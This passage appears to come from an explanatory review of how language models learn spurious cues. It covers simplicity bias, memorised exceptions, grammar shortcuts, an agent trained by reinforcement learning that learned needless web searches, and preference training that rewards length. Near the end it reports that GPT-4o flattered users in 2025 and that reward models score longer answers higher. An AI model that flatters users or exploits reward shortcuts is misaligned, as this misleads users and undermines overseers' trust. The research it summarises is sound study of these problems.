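In these experiments, the two features coincided perfectly, which they rarely do in data from real users. The ranking still suggests a risk for user groups, because language and spelling are among the most obvious differences between groups and can be easier for a model to learn than the properties that make an answer good.

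### How the amount of data changes the choice

More data can move a model from a spurious feature to the core feature, but it can also move it on to a different spurious feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. A rule that predicts the labels has two costs:

total cost = bits needed to describe the rule + N · extra bits per example

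N is the number of training examples, and the extra bits correct for the rule's imperfect predictions. The theory assumes that training finds the rule that needs the fewest bits in total. The numbers in this table are invented. The third rule infers the group from details of the prompt and then applies that group's own correlations.

| Rule | Bits to describe | Extra bits per example | Cheapest when N is |
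|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | 100 | 0.5 | below 3,000 |
| Core feature | 1,000 | 0.2 | 3,000 to 90,000 |
| Infer the group | 10,000 | 0.1 | above 90,000 |

With little data, the length of the rule's description matters most, so training favors the crude cue. With more data, the core feature's greater accuracy outweighs its complexity. With a great deal of data, even a small gain per example justifies the added complexity of learning the groups' signatures. This third rule is the most accurate for the training mixture, and it resembles the pooled prediction that weights each group's answer by the chance that the user belongs to that group. It can fail for a group absent from training.

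Marty and colleagues tested the theory with networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. One set-up used the digit's colour as a simple spurious cue, and the other used watermarks, which were complex because a network had to memorise many separate patterns to use them. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to the digit's shape in the first set-up, and from shape to watermarks in the second. The dataset sizes at which they switched had a correlation of 0.976 with the theory's predictions, although the change was gradual and the theory treats it as sudden.

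These experiments used small networks and images with cleanly separated features. Language models have also already learned a lot before fine-tuning starts, and Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn afterwards. That could help a model learn the core feature from fewer examples, but it could also help the model recognise a group by its style.

### Geometric and statistical skew

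By 2020, researchers usually explained reliance on spurious features by saying that the core feature was too noisy to be sufficient or that the spurious one was simpler. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) designed tasks that ruled out both explanations. The core feature always gave the right label and needed only a straight boundary, while the spurious feature was sometimes wrong. Training to minimize average loss still produced classifiers that used the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to two kinds of imbalance in the data.

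*Geometric skew* concerns how large a classifier's weights have to be. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and uses the sign of the total as the label. Given enough time, standard training on separable data approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score at least 1 away from zero on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues found that these weights grow with the number of training examples, perhaps because larger datasets contain more hard examples.

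If a spurious cue correctly sorts 950 of 1,000 training examples, the weights on the core feature mainly have to handle the other 50, and can be much smaller than if they had to separate all 1,000. Using both features therefore gives smaller weights overall, so training favours the combination even though the core feature alone could sort all 1,000.

Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w_s satisfies

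1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are rare, r is small. If r is 0.01, the weight on the cue, w_s, is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue in an example with a score of 1 would then lower the score to −0.6 or below, and the classifier would get the example wrong. If the exceptions are nearly as hard to fit as the full dataset, with r at 0.9, w_s can't exceed about 0.11.

*Statistical skew* arises because training stops after a limited time. At the start, the model is equally wrong on every example, and each update raises the cue's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. (This is the net agreement in Fazla and Hashemi's condition.) Later updates can reverse this increase, but they shrink as the errors shrink. The cue's influence relative to the core feature falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so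 halving it requires squaring the training time, for instance from 1,000 steps to a million.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each image in a set, one whose spurious feature matched the label and one whose spurious feature contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching versions until there were ten for every contradicting one. Duplication adds no new hard cases, so it creates no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set. If the same holds for text, repeating one group's prompts many times could strengthen a shortcut without adding information.

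Another of their experiments used photographs of cats and dogs, most tinted blue and a minority green. The tint was not correlated with the animal, but accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test image was green. The researchers attribute this to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between colour channels. A model can therefore do badly on images in a minority style even when the style appears unrelated to the label.

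The proofs cover linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks. These classifiers did not rely on the spurious feature when both skews were absent. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other kinds of failure with harder tasks and deeper networks, so removing these two skews from a language model's training data might not be enough.

### Memorised exceptions

A large model can reach zero error on its training data without learning the core feature, by using the shortcut for most examples and memorising the rest. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this with two image datasets in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour was correlated with gender, and blond men were the smallest group. In Waterbirds, most water birds appeared against water and most land birds against land. Training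 gave every group the same total weight, so each example from a small group counted more than one from a large group.

The smallest CelebA model, trained with extra weight on small groups, misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. As the network got wider, training error fell to zero and average test error improved, but worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the large models that fitted the training data perfectly had at least 42.4%. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every size.

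Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by counting how many examples the model must memorise under each strategy. In a training set of 1,000 examples, for example, the shortcut might give the right label for 900, leaving 100 exceptions to memorise. The core feature is harder to read and might give the wrong label for 200, spread evenly across the groups. Both strategies can reach zero training error, but the shortcut requires less memorising and therefore smaller weights, so training favours it. Memorising does not help with new examples, so the model will get nearly all new exceptions wrong, whereas using the core feature would have got 80% of them right.

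If the groups were equally large, the shortcut would leave 500 exceptions, and the model would rely on the core feature instead. In the researchers' simulations, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group once the groups were balanced. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently large model can misclassify at least two thirds of its worst group when a small one misclassifies less than a quarter. But the large-model result assumes an extreme imbalance, in which exceptions make up no more than about one example in 2,000.

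In the simple setting of *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), the model learns the spurious feature first and soon classifies the majority almost perfectly, so the remaining error comes from minority examples. To reduce that error, the model has to shift its weight to the core feature, unless it can memorise those examples and remove the error without the shift. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small set of neurons was critical for fitting minority examples during training but hardly affected the majority.

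For a language model, the risk probably depends on how often training repeats the same examples. Developers may train on a small fine-tuning dataset several times, which gives the model more chances to memorise exceptions than a single pass through a huge collection.

### Grammar as a sign of the subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that language models can learn to associate a grammatical pattern with a subject area. In their example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar sequence of parts of speech.

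In a controlled test, researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own grammatical template. The researchers kept the wording vague, so a sentence about a country said only that one thing had "a fundamental association with" another. The models could therefore use a sentence's grammar, but not its meaning, to identify its topic.

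The researchers then asked the models to complete facts using either the template for that kind of fact or one from another subject area. They also varied the words. The table gives the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models.

| Prompt | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wording, usual template | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Trained wording, template from another area | 42% | 51% | 40% |
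| Opposite words, usual template | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Random words, usual template | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Paraphrase, usual area | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Paraphrase, another area | 44% | 63% | 50% |

These models scored between 41 and 54 percentage points lower when prompts with the trained wording used a template from another subject area. Shaib and colleagues report a mean drop of 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the template stayed the same. But the models did not rely on grammar alone, since they gave mostly wrong answers when the template was filled with random words of the right parts of speech.

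The paraphrases are the most relevant test for someone using a model, because they kept the meaning but changed the grammar, as another person asking the same thing might. On these, the smallest model lost 40 points compared with the trained wording, while the largest lost 10. Larger models did better on paraphrases from the usual subject area, but they still did poorly on a template borrowed from another area.

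Each kind of fact in this synthetic dataset had only one template, a much stronger link than ordinary training data usually contains. The researchers therefore also tested models on FlanV2, a public collection of instructions built from a limited number of templates. One task was to judge the sentiment of tweets. When the prompts contained synonyms, the accuracy of OLMo 2 7B, which had trained on this data, fell from 85% on templates classed as familiar to 48% on the others, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy stayed at 33% with synonyms, but fell from 67% to 22% when the prompts contained opposite words.

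Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. A further weakness is that the method classed a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. A synonym version of a template that worked is likely to do better than a synonym version of one that failed, whatever the reason for the failure. The test itself therefore causes some of the drop, even for OLMo 2, so the synthetic experiment is stronger evidence.

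Learned links between grammar and subject can also affect whether a model refuses a request. Even a familiar instruction may work partly by association. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives an initial example, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in training. It also shows that reinforcement learning can improve results by making a model more likely to produce short cues that already lead it to reason.

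### Searching the web to solve a maths problem

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to associate a cue with an action. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search was useful, and 500 maths problems, for which Python was useful. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, which was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The agent received a reward for a correct final answer, whichever tools it used.

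After training the agent, the researchers gave it new maths problems with and without the formatting instruction. It searched the web on 23.4% of the problems with the instruction and 1.7% of those without it. An agent trained without the cue searched on 3.9% and 2.4%, respectively. On a second, easier set of maths problems, adding a label that resembled a web-index entry raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%.

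An unnecessary search may not change the final answer, because the agent can ignore what it finds. The reward then does not discourage the habit, and a test of final answers may not reveal it. After training, accuracy was 48.8% with the formatting instruction and 57.4% without it, but some of this gap may come from the instruction itself, since the model scored 54.6% with it and 58.2% without it before any training.

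The cues did not always work. When Yang and colleagues attached code-related labels to the maths problems, the agent made hardly any extra Python calls on factual questions from the same source as the training set. During training, its accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had barely changed on maths. The researchers suggest that the agent links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. The meaning of the labels also mattered, since code-related labels on the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points.

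The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. The formatting instruction raised searches by 21.7 points when all the training examples that contained it were factual questions, and by 11.7 points when 80% were. At 70% the effect was zero, and at 50% it was 2.1 points. A threshold like this would be consistent with Fazla and Hashemi's condition, in which a cue of a given strength needs a minimum level of agreement, although their theorem does not cover reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues trained each version only once, for 30 steps, so the exact threshold is uncertain. They removed the habit by penalising each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary.

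### Planted correlations that did little harm

Other spurious patterns have had little effect on accuracy. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, added patterns to 10% or 90% of the training examples for several tasks. They trained Llama 3 models of three sizes with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from answers marked as good or bad. The table gives average accuracy across the three sizes, first with the pattern in 10% of examples, then in 90%.

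| Pattern in the preferred answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Documents: answer found late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents: includes a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Maths: includes certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
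| Maths: result always from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |

Accuracy fell most when training taught models to reply that a document contained no answer. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples, and this reply takes the place of an answer to the question. An irrelevant date or common word can appear in a correct answer without making it wrong, which may explain why those patterns left accuracy almost unchanged. The models may still have learned them, because the test measured correctness and did not count how often the models added dates.

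The results do not give a simple ranking of the three methods. Supervised fine-tuning was more accurate on most of the document tasks but lost more accuracy when the damaging patterns became common. The preference methods were much more accurate at maths at both levels. Maths accuracy with supervised fine-tuning even rose by 10.5 points when most of the answers lay between 1 and 5. Nearly every model scored close to zero on two difficult instruction-following tasks, so those tasks are of little use for judging robustness.

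### Users who phrase requests differently

A group with its own way of phrasing requests could plausibly trigger the wrong association, but this is an inference, because none of the language-model experiments sampled prompts from real user groups.

Relying on easy cues could cause errors for a particular group of users in two ways. Their prompts might lack a cue the model relies on. For example, second-language English speakers might ask an ordinary question with an unusual word order, much like the paraphrases that reduced OLMo 2's accuracy. Or their prompts might contain a cue that the model associates with a different task. A teacher who ends every maths question with the same formatting instruction could get needless web searches if the training prompts with that instruction were mostly factual questions.

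A phrasing cue poses the greatest risk when it is easy to detect, nearly always accompanies one kind of answer in training, and leads the model to do something that conflicts with what the user needs. The tool-choice results suggest that a weak correlation may have little effect, and the planted dates and common words show that even a strong one can leave accuracy intact. A group that supplies few training prompts also supplies few exceptions to a correlation, and a large model may simply memorise those exceptions.

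## How preference training gives weight to irrelevant features

An answer can score higher for features that don't make it better. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher regardless of quality, and they can score numbered lists and other formatting too highly. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) treat these biases as cases of a general problem and derive a formula for the weight that preference training gives each feature of an answer.

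### The formula for the learned weights

Suppose a model's score for an answer is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy, length and the number of bullet points. For each pair of answers in the training data, the feature difference is

Δ = features of the preferred answer − features of the rejected answer

Two averages over the training pairs determine the learned weights:

μ = average of Δ

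Σ = average of ΔΔᵀ

The list μ shows how much more of each feature the preferred answers have on average. Σ is a matrix with one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal entries are the average squared differences in each feature, which are close to the variances when μ is small. The other entries, the cross-moments, are positive when the answer with more of one feature tends to have more of the other.

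Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average of −log σ(β θ·Δ). Here θ is the list of changes from the reference model's weights, and β is a setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to that reference. As before, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the Bradley–Terry curve. At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero, so

average of (1 − σ(β θ·Δ)) · Δ = 0

The factor in front of Δ is the probability that the model gives to the rejected answer, so the pairs that the model gets wrong count most. For small differences in score, σ(z) is approximately 1/2 + z/4. Substituting this gives

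μ/2 − (β/4) Σθ = 0

and therefore

θ = (2/β) Σ⁻¹ μ

The straight-line approximation is off by less than 0.02 when z is between −1 and 1, and by less than 0.12 when z is between −2 and 2. The formula also applies to ordinary reward models, which use the same loss with β equal to 1 and weights that start at zero.

### Accuracy and length

An invented example with two features shows how the formula works. The core feature is +1 if annotators preferred the more accurate answer and −1 if they preferred the less accurate one. The spurious feature is +1 if they preferred the longer answer and −1 if they preferred the shorter one. Both squares are always 1, so the diagonal entries of Σ are 1. The longer answer is the more accurate one in 70% of pairs, so the cross-moment is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

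Annotators pick the more accurate answer 52.5% of the time, so its mean, μ_c, is 0.05. (They are barely better than chance, which keeps the scores small enough for the approximation.) Writing μ_s for the mean of the spurious feature, and measuring weights in units of 2/β, the formula becomes

core weight = (μ_c − 0.4 μ_s) / 0.84

spurious weight = (μ_s − 0.4 μ_c) / 0.84

where 0.84 is 1 − 0.4². The result depends on how often the longer answer wins.

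| Longer answer wins | μ_s | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 0 | 0.060 | −0.024 |
| 51% of pairs | 0.02 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 52% of pairs | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.024 |

Moya and colleagues identify two ways a spurious feature gets weight. *Mean bias*, the term μ_s, arises when preferred answers have more of the feature on average. *Leakage*, the term −0.4 μ_c, comes from the correlation between the spurious and core features. In this example, leakage alone makes the weight on length negative, although its name suggests that length gains weight from accuracy.

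The middle row shows why. If annotators cared only about accuracy, the longer answer would still win 0.525 × 0.7 + 0.475 × 0.3 = 51% of the time, because it is slightly more often the more accurate one. At that rate, the best-fitting weight on length is zero. The weight is negative if longer answers win only 50% of pairs, which is less than their accuracy predicts, and positive if they win 52%, which is more.

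### When the channels cancel

Moya and colleagues prove that if either channel is present, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that exceptions exist but have probability zero if the numbers in μ and Σ are drawn from a continuous distribution. In the example, the weight is zero only if the spurious mean is exactly 0.02.

But μ and Σ are not independent random numbers, because the same annotators and the same answers produce both. Take the two answers in random order and let D be the difference in their features, with D_c the core part. Suppose the annotator prefers the first answer with probability σ(w·D_c), where w is the list of weights that the annotator gives to the core features. This is a logistic model in the core features alone. For small differences, the probability that the first answer wins minus the probability that it loses is about w·D_c/2. Averaging over pairs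 gives

μ ≈ ½ Σ (w, 0)

where the zero stands for the spurious features. Putting this into the formula gives θ = (1/β)(w, 0). The spurious weight is zero however strongly length and accuracy are correlated.

The cancellation also holds without the straight-line approximation. With unlimited data, only the weights (w, 0) reproduce the annotators' choice probabilities exactly, so they also minimise the full DPO loss. The "exceptional" case is therefore one in which annotators ignore irrelevant features and make choices in the way a standard model assumes. Moya and colleagues themselves assume that changing only the spurious features would not change preferences.

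In their appendix, they acknowledge that the weight can vanish through exact cancellation, but they dismiss this as an event of probability zero and don't connect it to logistic choices. Elsewhere they correctly point out that their theory doesn't need a Bradley–Terry model of annotators, since it depends only on the averages μ and Σ. The theorem therefore applies to any annotators whose choices don't produce the cancellation, but it doesn't show that such annotators are typical.

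The appendix also contains a simulation in which the labels depended only on the core features, through a logistic model. The spurious weights rose above the formula's prediction and then drifted downward, but were still above it after 15,000 training steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to scores too large for the approximation. Slow convergence may also have contributed. At the start of training, each weight grows in proportion to its entry in μ, so length gains weight whenever longer answers win more often, even if its final weight will be zero. In the middle row of the table, the weight on length would climb to about 0.008, when the weight on accuracy was 0.031, and then return to zero. Developers often stop training well before convergence, so some of this temporary weight could remain in the finished model.

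In another simulation, the labels again depended only on the core features, yet accuracy settled just below chance when the researchers reversed the spurious features. A fully trained model should have ignored the reversal, and Moya and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

### Mismeasured and missing features

An irrelevant feature can gain weight when the model measures the core feature inaccurately. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy and pick the more accurate answer 53.5% of the time, and the longer answer is the more accurate one in 78% of pairs. If the model incorrectly identifies the more accurate answer in a random 15% of pairs, the averages it learns from are very close to those behind the bottom row of the table. Length gets a weight of about 0.024 because it helps correct these errors.

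A missing core feature has a similar effect. Annotators may value completeness, and if the model has no separate measure of it, length can serve as a proxy. The logistic model can also be wrong about how annotators value a feature. For instance, they may stop caring about extra accuracy once an answer is good enough, while the model's score keeps rising linearly. If length correlates with the resulting error, it will get some weight. The exact shape of the choice curve matters less, because when the feature differences are jointly Gaussian, the channels cancel for any curve that depends only on a weighted sum of the core features.

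In all these cases, the spurious feature helps to predict preferences in the training data, so removing its influence can lower accuracy on prompts like those in training, even if it improves accuracy elsewhere. Several of Moya and colleagues' experiments have this structure. In one, a small neural network judged quality from ten noisy core features and a shortcut. The listed noise settings suggest that the shortcut followed quality much more closely than the core features did, so it would be surprising if the network had ignored it.

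### Weights from pooled groups

The mean of pooled data is the average of the groups' means, weighted by their shares. If every group has the same Σ, the formula therefore gives

pooled θ = Σ_g share_g · θ_g

where θ_g is the list of weights that training on group g alone would produce, and Σ_g here means a sum over groups. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the comparisons and would give length a weight of 0.03, while group B would give it −0.06. The pooled weight is 0.027 − 0.006 = 0.021. B's members dislike length twice as strongly as A's members like it, but the majority still sets the sign. B could reverse it only if its weight were more than nine times as large as A's.

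This example involves real disagreement about length, which also affects rankings through the Borda count. But pooling can give weight to length even when nobody has a preference about it. Suppose half the comparisons come from experts and half from beginners. Experts can check facts, and they choose the more accurate answer 55% of the time. On their prompts, the longer answer is more accurate in 90% of pairs. Beginners can't check facts, so they choose at random, and on their prompts length is unrelated to accuracy.

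Training on either group alone gives length a weight of zero. In the pooled data, the more accurate answer wins 52.5% of pairs, the longer answer wins 52%, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 70%. These figures match the bottom row of the table, so the pooled model gives length a weight of 0.024.

The model gives length weight because length helps indicate which group made the choice. When the longer answer is more accurate, the chance that an expert made the choice is 64%, compared with 17% when the shorter answer is more accurate. The more accurate answer is therefore chosen more often in the first kind of pair (53.2%) than in the second (50.8%), and a model without a group label can reproduce this difference only by giving length some weight. It then gives length the same weight in answers to beginners, for whom length is no guide to accuracy. This would not happen if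 both groups gave accuracy the same weight, even if length and accuracy were correlated in only one of them.

The same μ and Σ can come from annotators who slightly favour length, a model that measures accuracy incorrectly, or a mix of experts and beginners. A developer who knew only these averages could predict the weight on length but couldn't tell which of these causes produced it.

### More data from the same source

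Collecting more comparisons from the same people and prompts makes the estimates of μ and Σ more precise but doesn't change the averages being estimated. The weight of 0.024 in the example would have a standard error of about 0.011 with 10,000 pairs and about 0.001 with a million, so training on more pairs would produce the same unwanted weight more reliably.

Moya and colleagues divide the resulting loss in use into two parts. The estimation term comes from having a limited sample and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The shift term is the gap between the weights that are best for the training data and those that are best for the data the model meets in use, and it doesn't depend on the sample size. If the core features keep the same means, the change in the training objective between the two settings is approximately

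(β/2) · θ_s · (μ_s in use − μ_s in training)

where θ_s is the spurious weight. Harm requires both a spurious weight and a change in how the feature relates to good answers. If long answers remain just as common among the preferred ones, relying on length does no damage. If length becomes unrelated to quality, the systematic advantage disappears, but length still adds noise to each comparison. If the relationship reverses, length counts against the better answer.

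The same plateau appears in a small neural network, which the linear theory does not cover. Moya and colleagues trained the network on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs and then reversed the spurious features. Accuracy stayed at about 25%, far below chance, as the training set grew.

More data can help if it comes from a different source, such as a group in which length and quality are unrelated, because it changes the averages. More data can also help a model detect the core features more accurately. The linear theory leaves out this effect because it treats the features as fixed.

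### Training on ties

To reduce the spurious weights, Moya and colleagues propose *tie training*. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, such as a concise hotel recommendation and a wordier one that is no more useful. The developer picks the "winner" of each tie at random and adds the pair to the ordinary training data, without changing the DPO loss.

Random labels for tied answers push the model towards scoring both answers equally. If the model scores the longer answer two points higher, it gives that answer an 88% chance of winning. A label that agrees with this pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.12, while a label that disagrees pushes them together with a strength of 0.88. Over many ties, the stronger push dominates until the scores are equal. The labels have to favour each side equally often, since always choosing the longer answer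 would strengthen the bias.

In the formula, ties have a mean difference of zero and no difference in core features, so they add only to the spurious part of Σ. The amount they add is the number of ties per ordinary pair multiplied by their average squared difference in the spurious feature. One tie per ordinary pair, with a difference of 1, raises the spurious variance in the example from 1 to 2. The weights in the bottom row of the table become

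core weight = (2 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.04) / 1.84 ≈ 0.046

spurious weight = (0.04 − 0.4 × 0.05) / 1.84 ≈ 0.011

The weight on length falls from 0.024 to 0.011, while the weight on accuracy rises from 0.040 to 0.046. Accuracy gains weight because length now explains less of the preference for responses that are both longer and more accurate. As more ties are added, the weight on accuracy approaches 0.05 and the weight on length approaches zero, the same result as training without the length feature.

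Each further reduction in the weight on length takes more ties. Halving the original weight requires adding 0.84 to the variance, while cutting it to a tenth requires adding 7.56. A tie's effect grows with the square of the difference in length between its two answers, so if the answers differ by twice as much, only a quarter as many ties are needed.

With many features, adding ties can change how the remaining features share credit in a way that strengthens the pull towards spurious features, so for their proof Moya and colleagues also have to assume that the set of ties does not have this effect. The tied answers need not be exactly equal. In a linear simulation, ties with small random differences in the core features still reduced the spurious weights, provided the spurious differences were much larger.

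### Choosing between hotels

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model by generating hotel descriptions. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance from the user's destination, star rating and relevant amenities. The descriptions also gave irrelevant details, including street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees. In the training data, these details correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's true value, so better hotels also had newer buildings and larger lobbies.

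The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs of hotels. They then tested it on three sets of 2,000 pairs. The irrelevant details followed the same pattern as in training in the first set, were unrelated to value in the second, and followed the reverse pattern in the third. The researchers repeated the experiment after adding ties, pairs of hotels almost equal in value, until these made up 30% of the training set. In high-contrast ties, the two hotels had irrelevant details from opposite extremes. In low-contrast ties, the details followed value and so were similar. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel.

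| Training data | Same pattern | No pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

High-contrast ties raised accuracy on the reversed set by 22.5 percentage points without reducing it on the original pattern. The models trained with ties also saw more examples, but the researchers added both kinds of tie in equal numbers, so this can't explain the difference between them. In a separate series of runs, the first 10% of ties produced about half of the total gain, raising accuracy on the reversed set from 64.1% to about 75.5%. Accuracy reached 86.4% when ties made up half of the data.

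High-contrast ties led to better results on the reversed pattern than on no pattern, possibly because a small weight on the irrelevant details remained. When the pattern is reversed, the details reduce the better hotel's lead roughly in proportion to that lead, so a small weight doesn't overturn it. When there is no pattern, the details are random and can overturn a narrow lead.

The task gives the model a strong incentive to use the irrelevant details, because they predict value almost perfectly, while judging value directly requires combining price, distance, stars and amenities. The experiment therefore resembles the case in which a core feature is badly measured. It shows that DPO can teach a language model to rely on such details and that ties can reduce this reliance, but it does not show how much weight length or formatting gets in ordinary preference data.

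### Selecting the most useful ties

Some ties teach a model much more than others. In October 2026, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, worked out how to choose a small number from a larger pool. They first train a model on the ordinary comparisons and record the margin m, the difference between the scores it gives to the two answers in each tie. Averaged over both possible labels, the gradient of the loss for that tie is

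(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

where d is the difference in the spurious features. If the model already gives both answers the same score, m is zero and the tie has no effect. The simplest selection rule is therefore to keep the ties with the largest margins, whichever answer is ahead. This only requires running the model on each tie. Moya and colleagues prove that no other rule based on margins alone does better on average, to a first approximation, if the spurious differences follow a particular Gaussian distribution.

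The researchers also tested a rule that needs more computation because it estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. It did about as well as the margin rule on hotels and slightly worse on the second task. That task used pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer from a public dataset, and the researchers added small blue diamond emojis to the answers. The safe answer was always the right choice, and in training it usually had more diamonds. Each tie paired the safe answer with its diamonds and the same answer without them.

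The table shows accuracy when the irrelevant pattern was reversed. The researchers rebuilt the hotel task for this paper, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The Llama results are averages over three seeds, while the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, come from a single seed.

| Task and model | 500 random ties | 500 ties with largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
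|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Llama 1B | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, Llama 1B | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Hotels, Qwen 4B | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% |
| Emojis, Qwen 4B | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% |

Without any ties, accuracy on the reversed hotels was 30.5% for Llama and 12.7% for Qwen. Qwen, the larger model, relied more on the irrelevant details, but the two models also come from different families, so size may not explain the difference. Selecting ties by margin helped in every case, but less than using the full pool.

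High accuracy on a reversed pattern could also mean that a model has learned the opposite shortcut, such as preferring hotels with small lobbies. Moya and colleagues therefore tested the models on hotels whose irrelevant details were unrelated to value, where a shortcut in either direction would lower accuracy. Llama's accuracy on these hotels was 92.9% with the 500 selected ties, compared with 85.7% with 500 random ties and 73.4% with none, so the selected ties had not simply reversed the shortcut.

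Removing the spurious pattern sometimes reduced accuracy on data where the pattern still held. Accuracy did not fall on hotels, but Llama's accuracy on the original emoji pattern fell from 96.1% to 92.6% with the full pool. The diamonds had helped Llama predict the right answer. Spurious features can help in this way when a model detects the core feature imperfectly.

Including the ties from the start of preference training worked better than training a finished model further on the full pool. Further training raised the finished Llama model's accuracy on the reversed hotels to only 80.2%, compared with 95.3% for a fresh start. Better accuracy does not guarantee that a model has stopped using a shortcut, and further training made this model more sensitive to the irrelevant details. Its average squared margin on new ties rose from 27.4 to 32.8, compared with 0.5 for a fresh start.

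### Deciding which answers are equal

Tie training moves the difficulty from the loss function to the choice of pairs. Someone has to judge that two answers are equally good, which requires knowing which of their differences are irrelevant. In the hotel task, the researchers had written the formula for value themselves, but developers have no such formula for judging a letter to a landlord.

Moya and colleagues reply that a developer need not identify the spurious feature exactly. If there are plausible candidates, such as length, style or formatting, an editor can vary them while preserving the content. If there are no candidates, they suggest building tie-like pairs from answers to different prompts, which would vary many features at once. Their later paper is more cautious about this option because answers written for different prompts usually differ in core features too, so the theory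 doesn't apply to them. They describe how to build a useful pool without a known spurious feature as an open question.

A biased judge is a more serious problem than an imprecise one, because random errors mostly weaken the method, while a consistent error teaches the model the judge's bias. Suppose a judge treats each extra paragraph as worth half a point of accuracy. When this judge rates a longer and a shorter answer as equal, the longer one is less accurate. To become indifferent between them, a model has to value a paragraph at half a point of accuracy, as the judge does.

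A pair can be a tie on average even when every user has a preference. If equal numbers of American and British cooks compare two recipes that differ only in the temperature scale, each recipe wins half of the time. Treating the pair as a tie would teach the model that the scale doesn't matter, although it matters to every cook. A developer would need to check that each group is indifferent before treating a pair as a tie. The Malaysian judges described earlier often accepted more than one answer to the same prompt, so suitable pairs may not be rare, but a judge can accept two answers and still prefer one.

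Another limitation is that the language models in both papers had only one or four billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading assistants have, and the researchers had planted all the spurious patterns. Moya and colleagues argue that natural preference data mix core and spurious features too thoroughly for a direct test of the theory, and they leave larger models and natural data to future work. The plain-language summary of *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* nevertheless presents the theory as a partial explanation of why chatbots write needlessly long answers or tell users what they want to hear, as GPT-4o did in 2025. This is consistent with the theory, but the language-model experiments did not measure length or flattery.

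## Two cases from ChatGPT: creature metaphors and flattery

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two unintended changes that training caused in ChatGPT's behaviour. In 2025 a new version flattered people, and later versions began to mention goblins over the following months. The mentions of goblins came from training meant for a small, identifiable group of users. The flattery may have harmed some groups more than others, but the evidence for that is indirect.

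### A reward for playful answers

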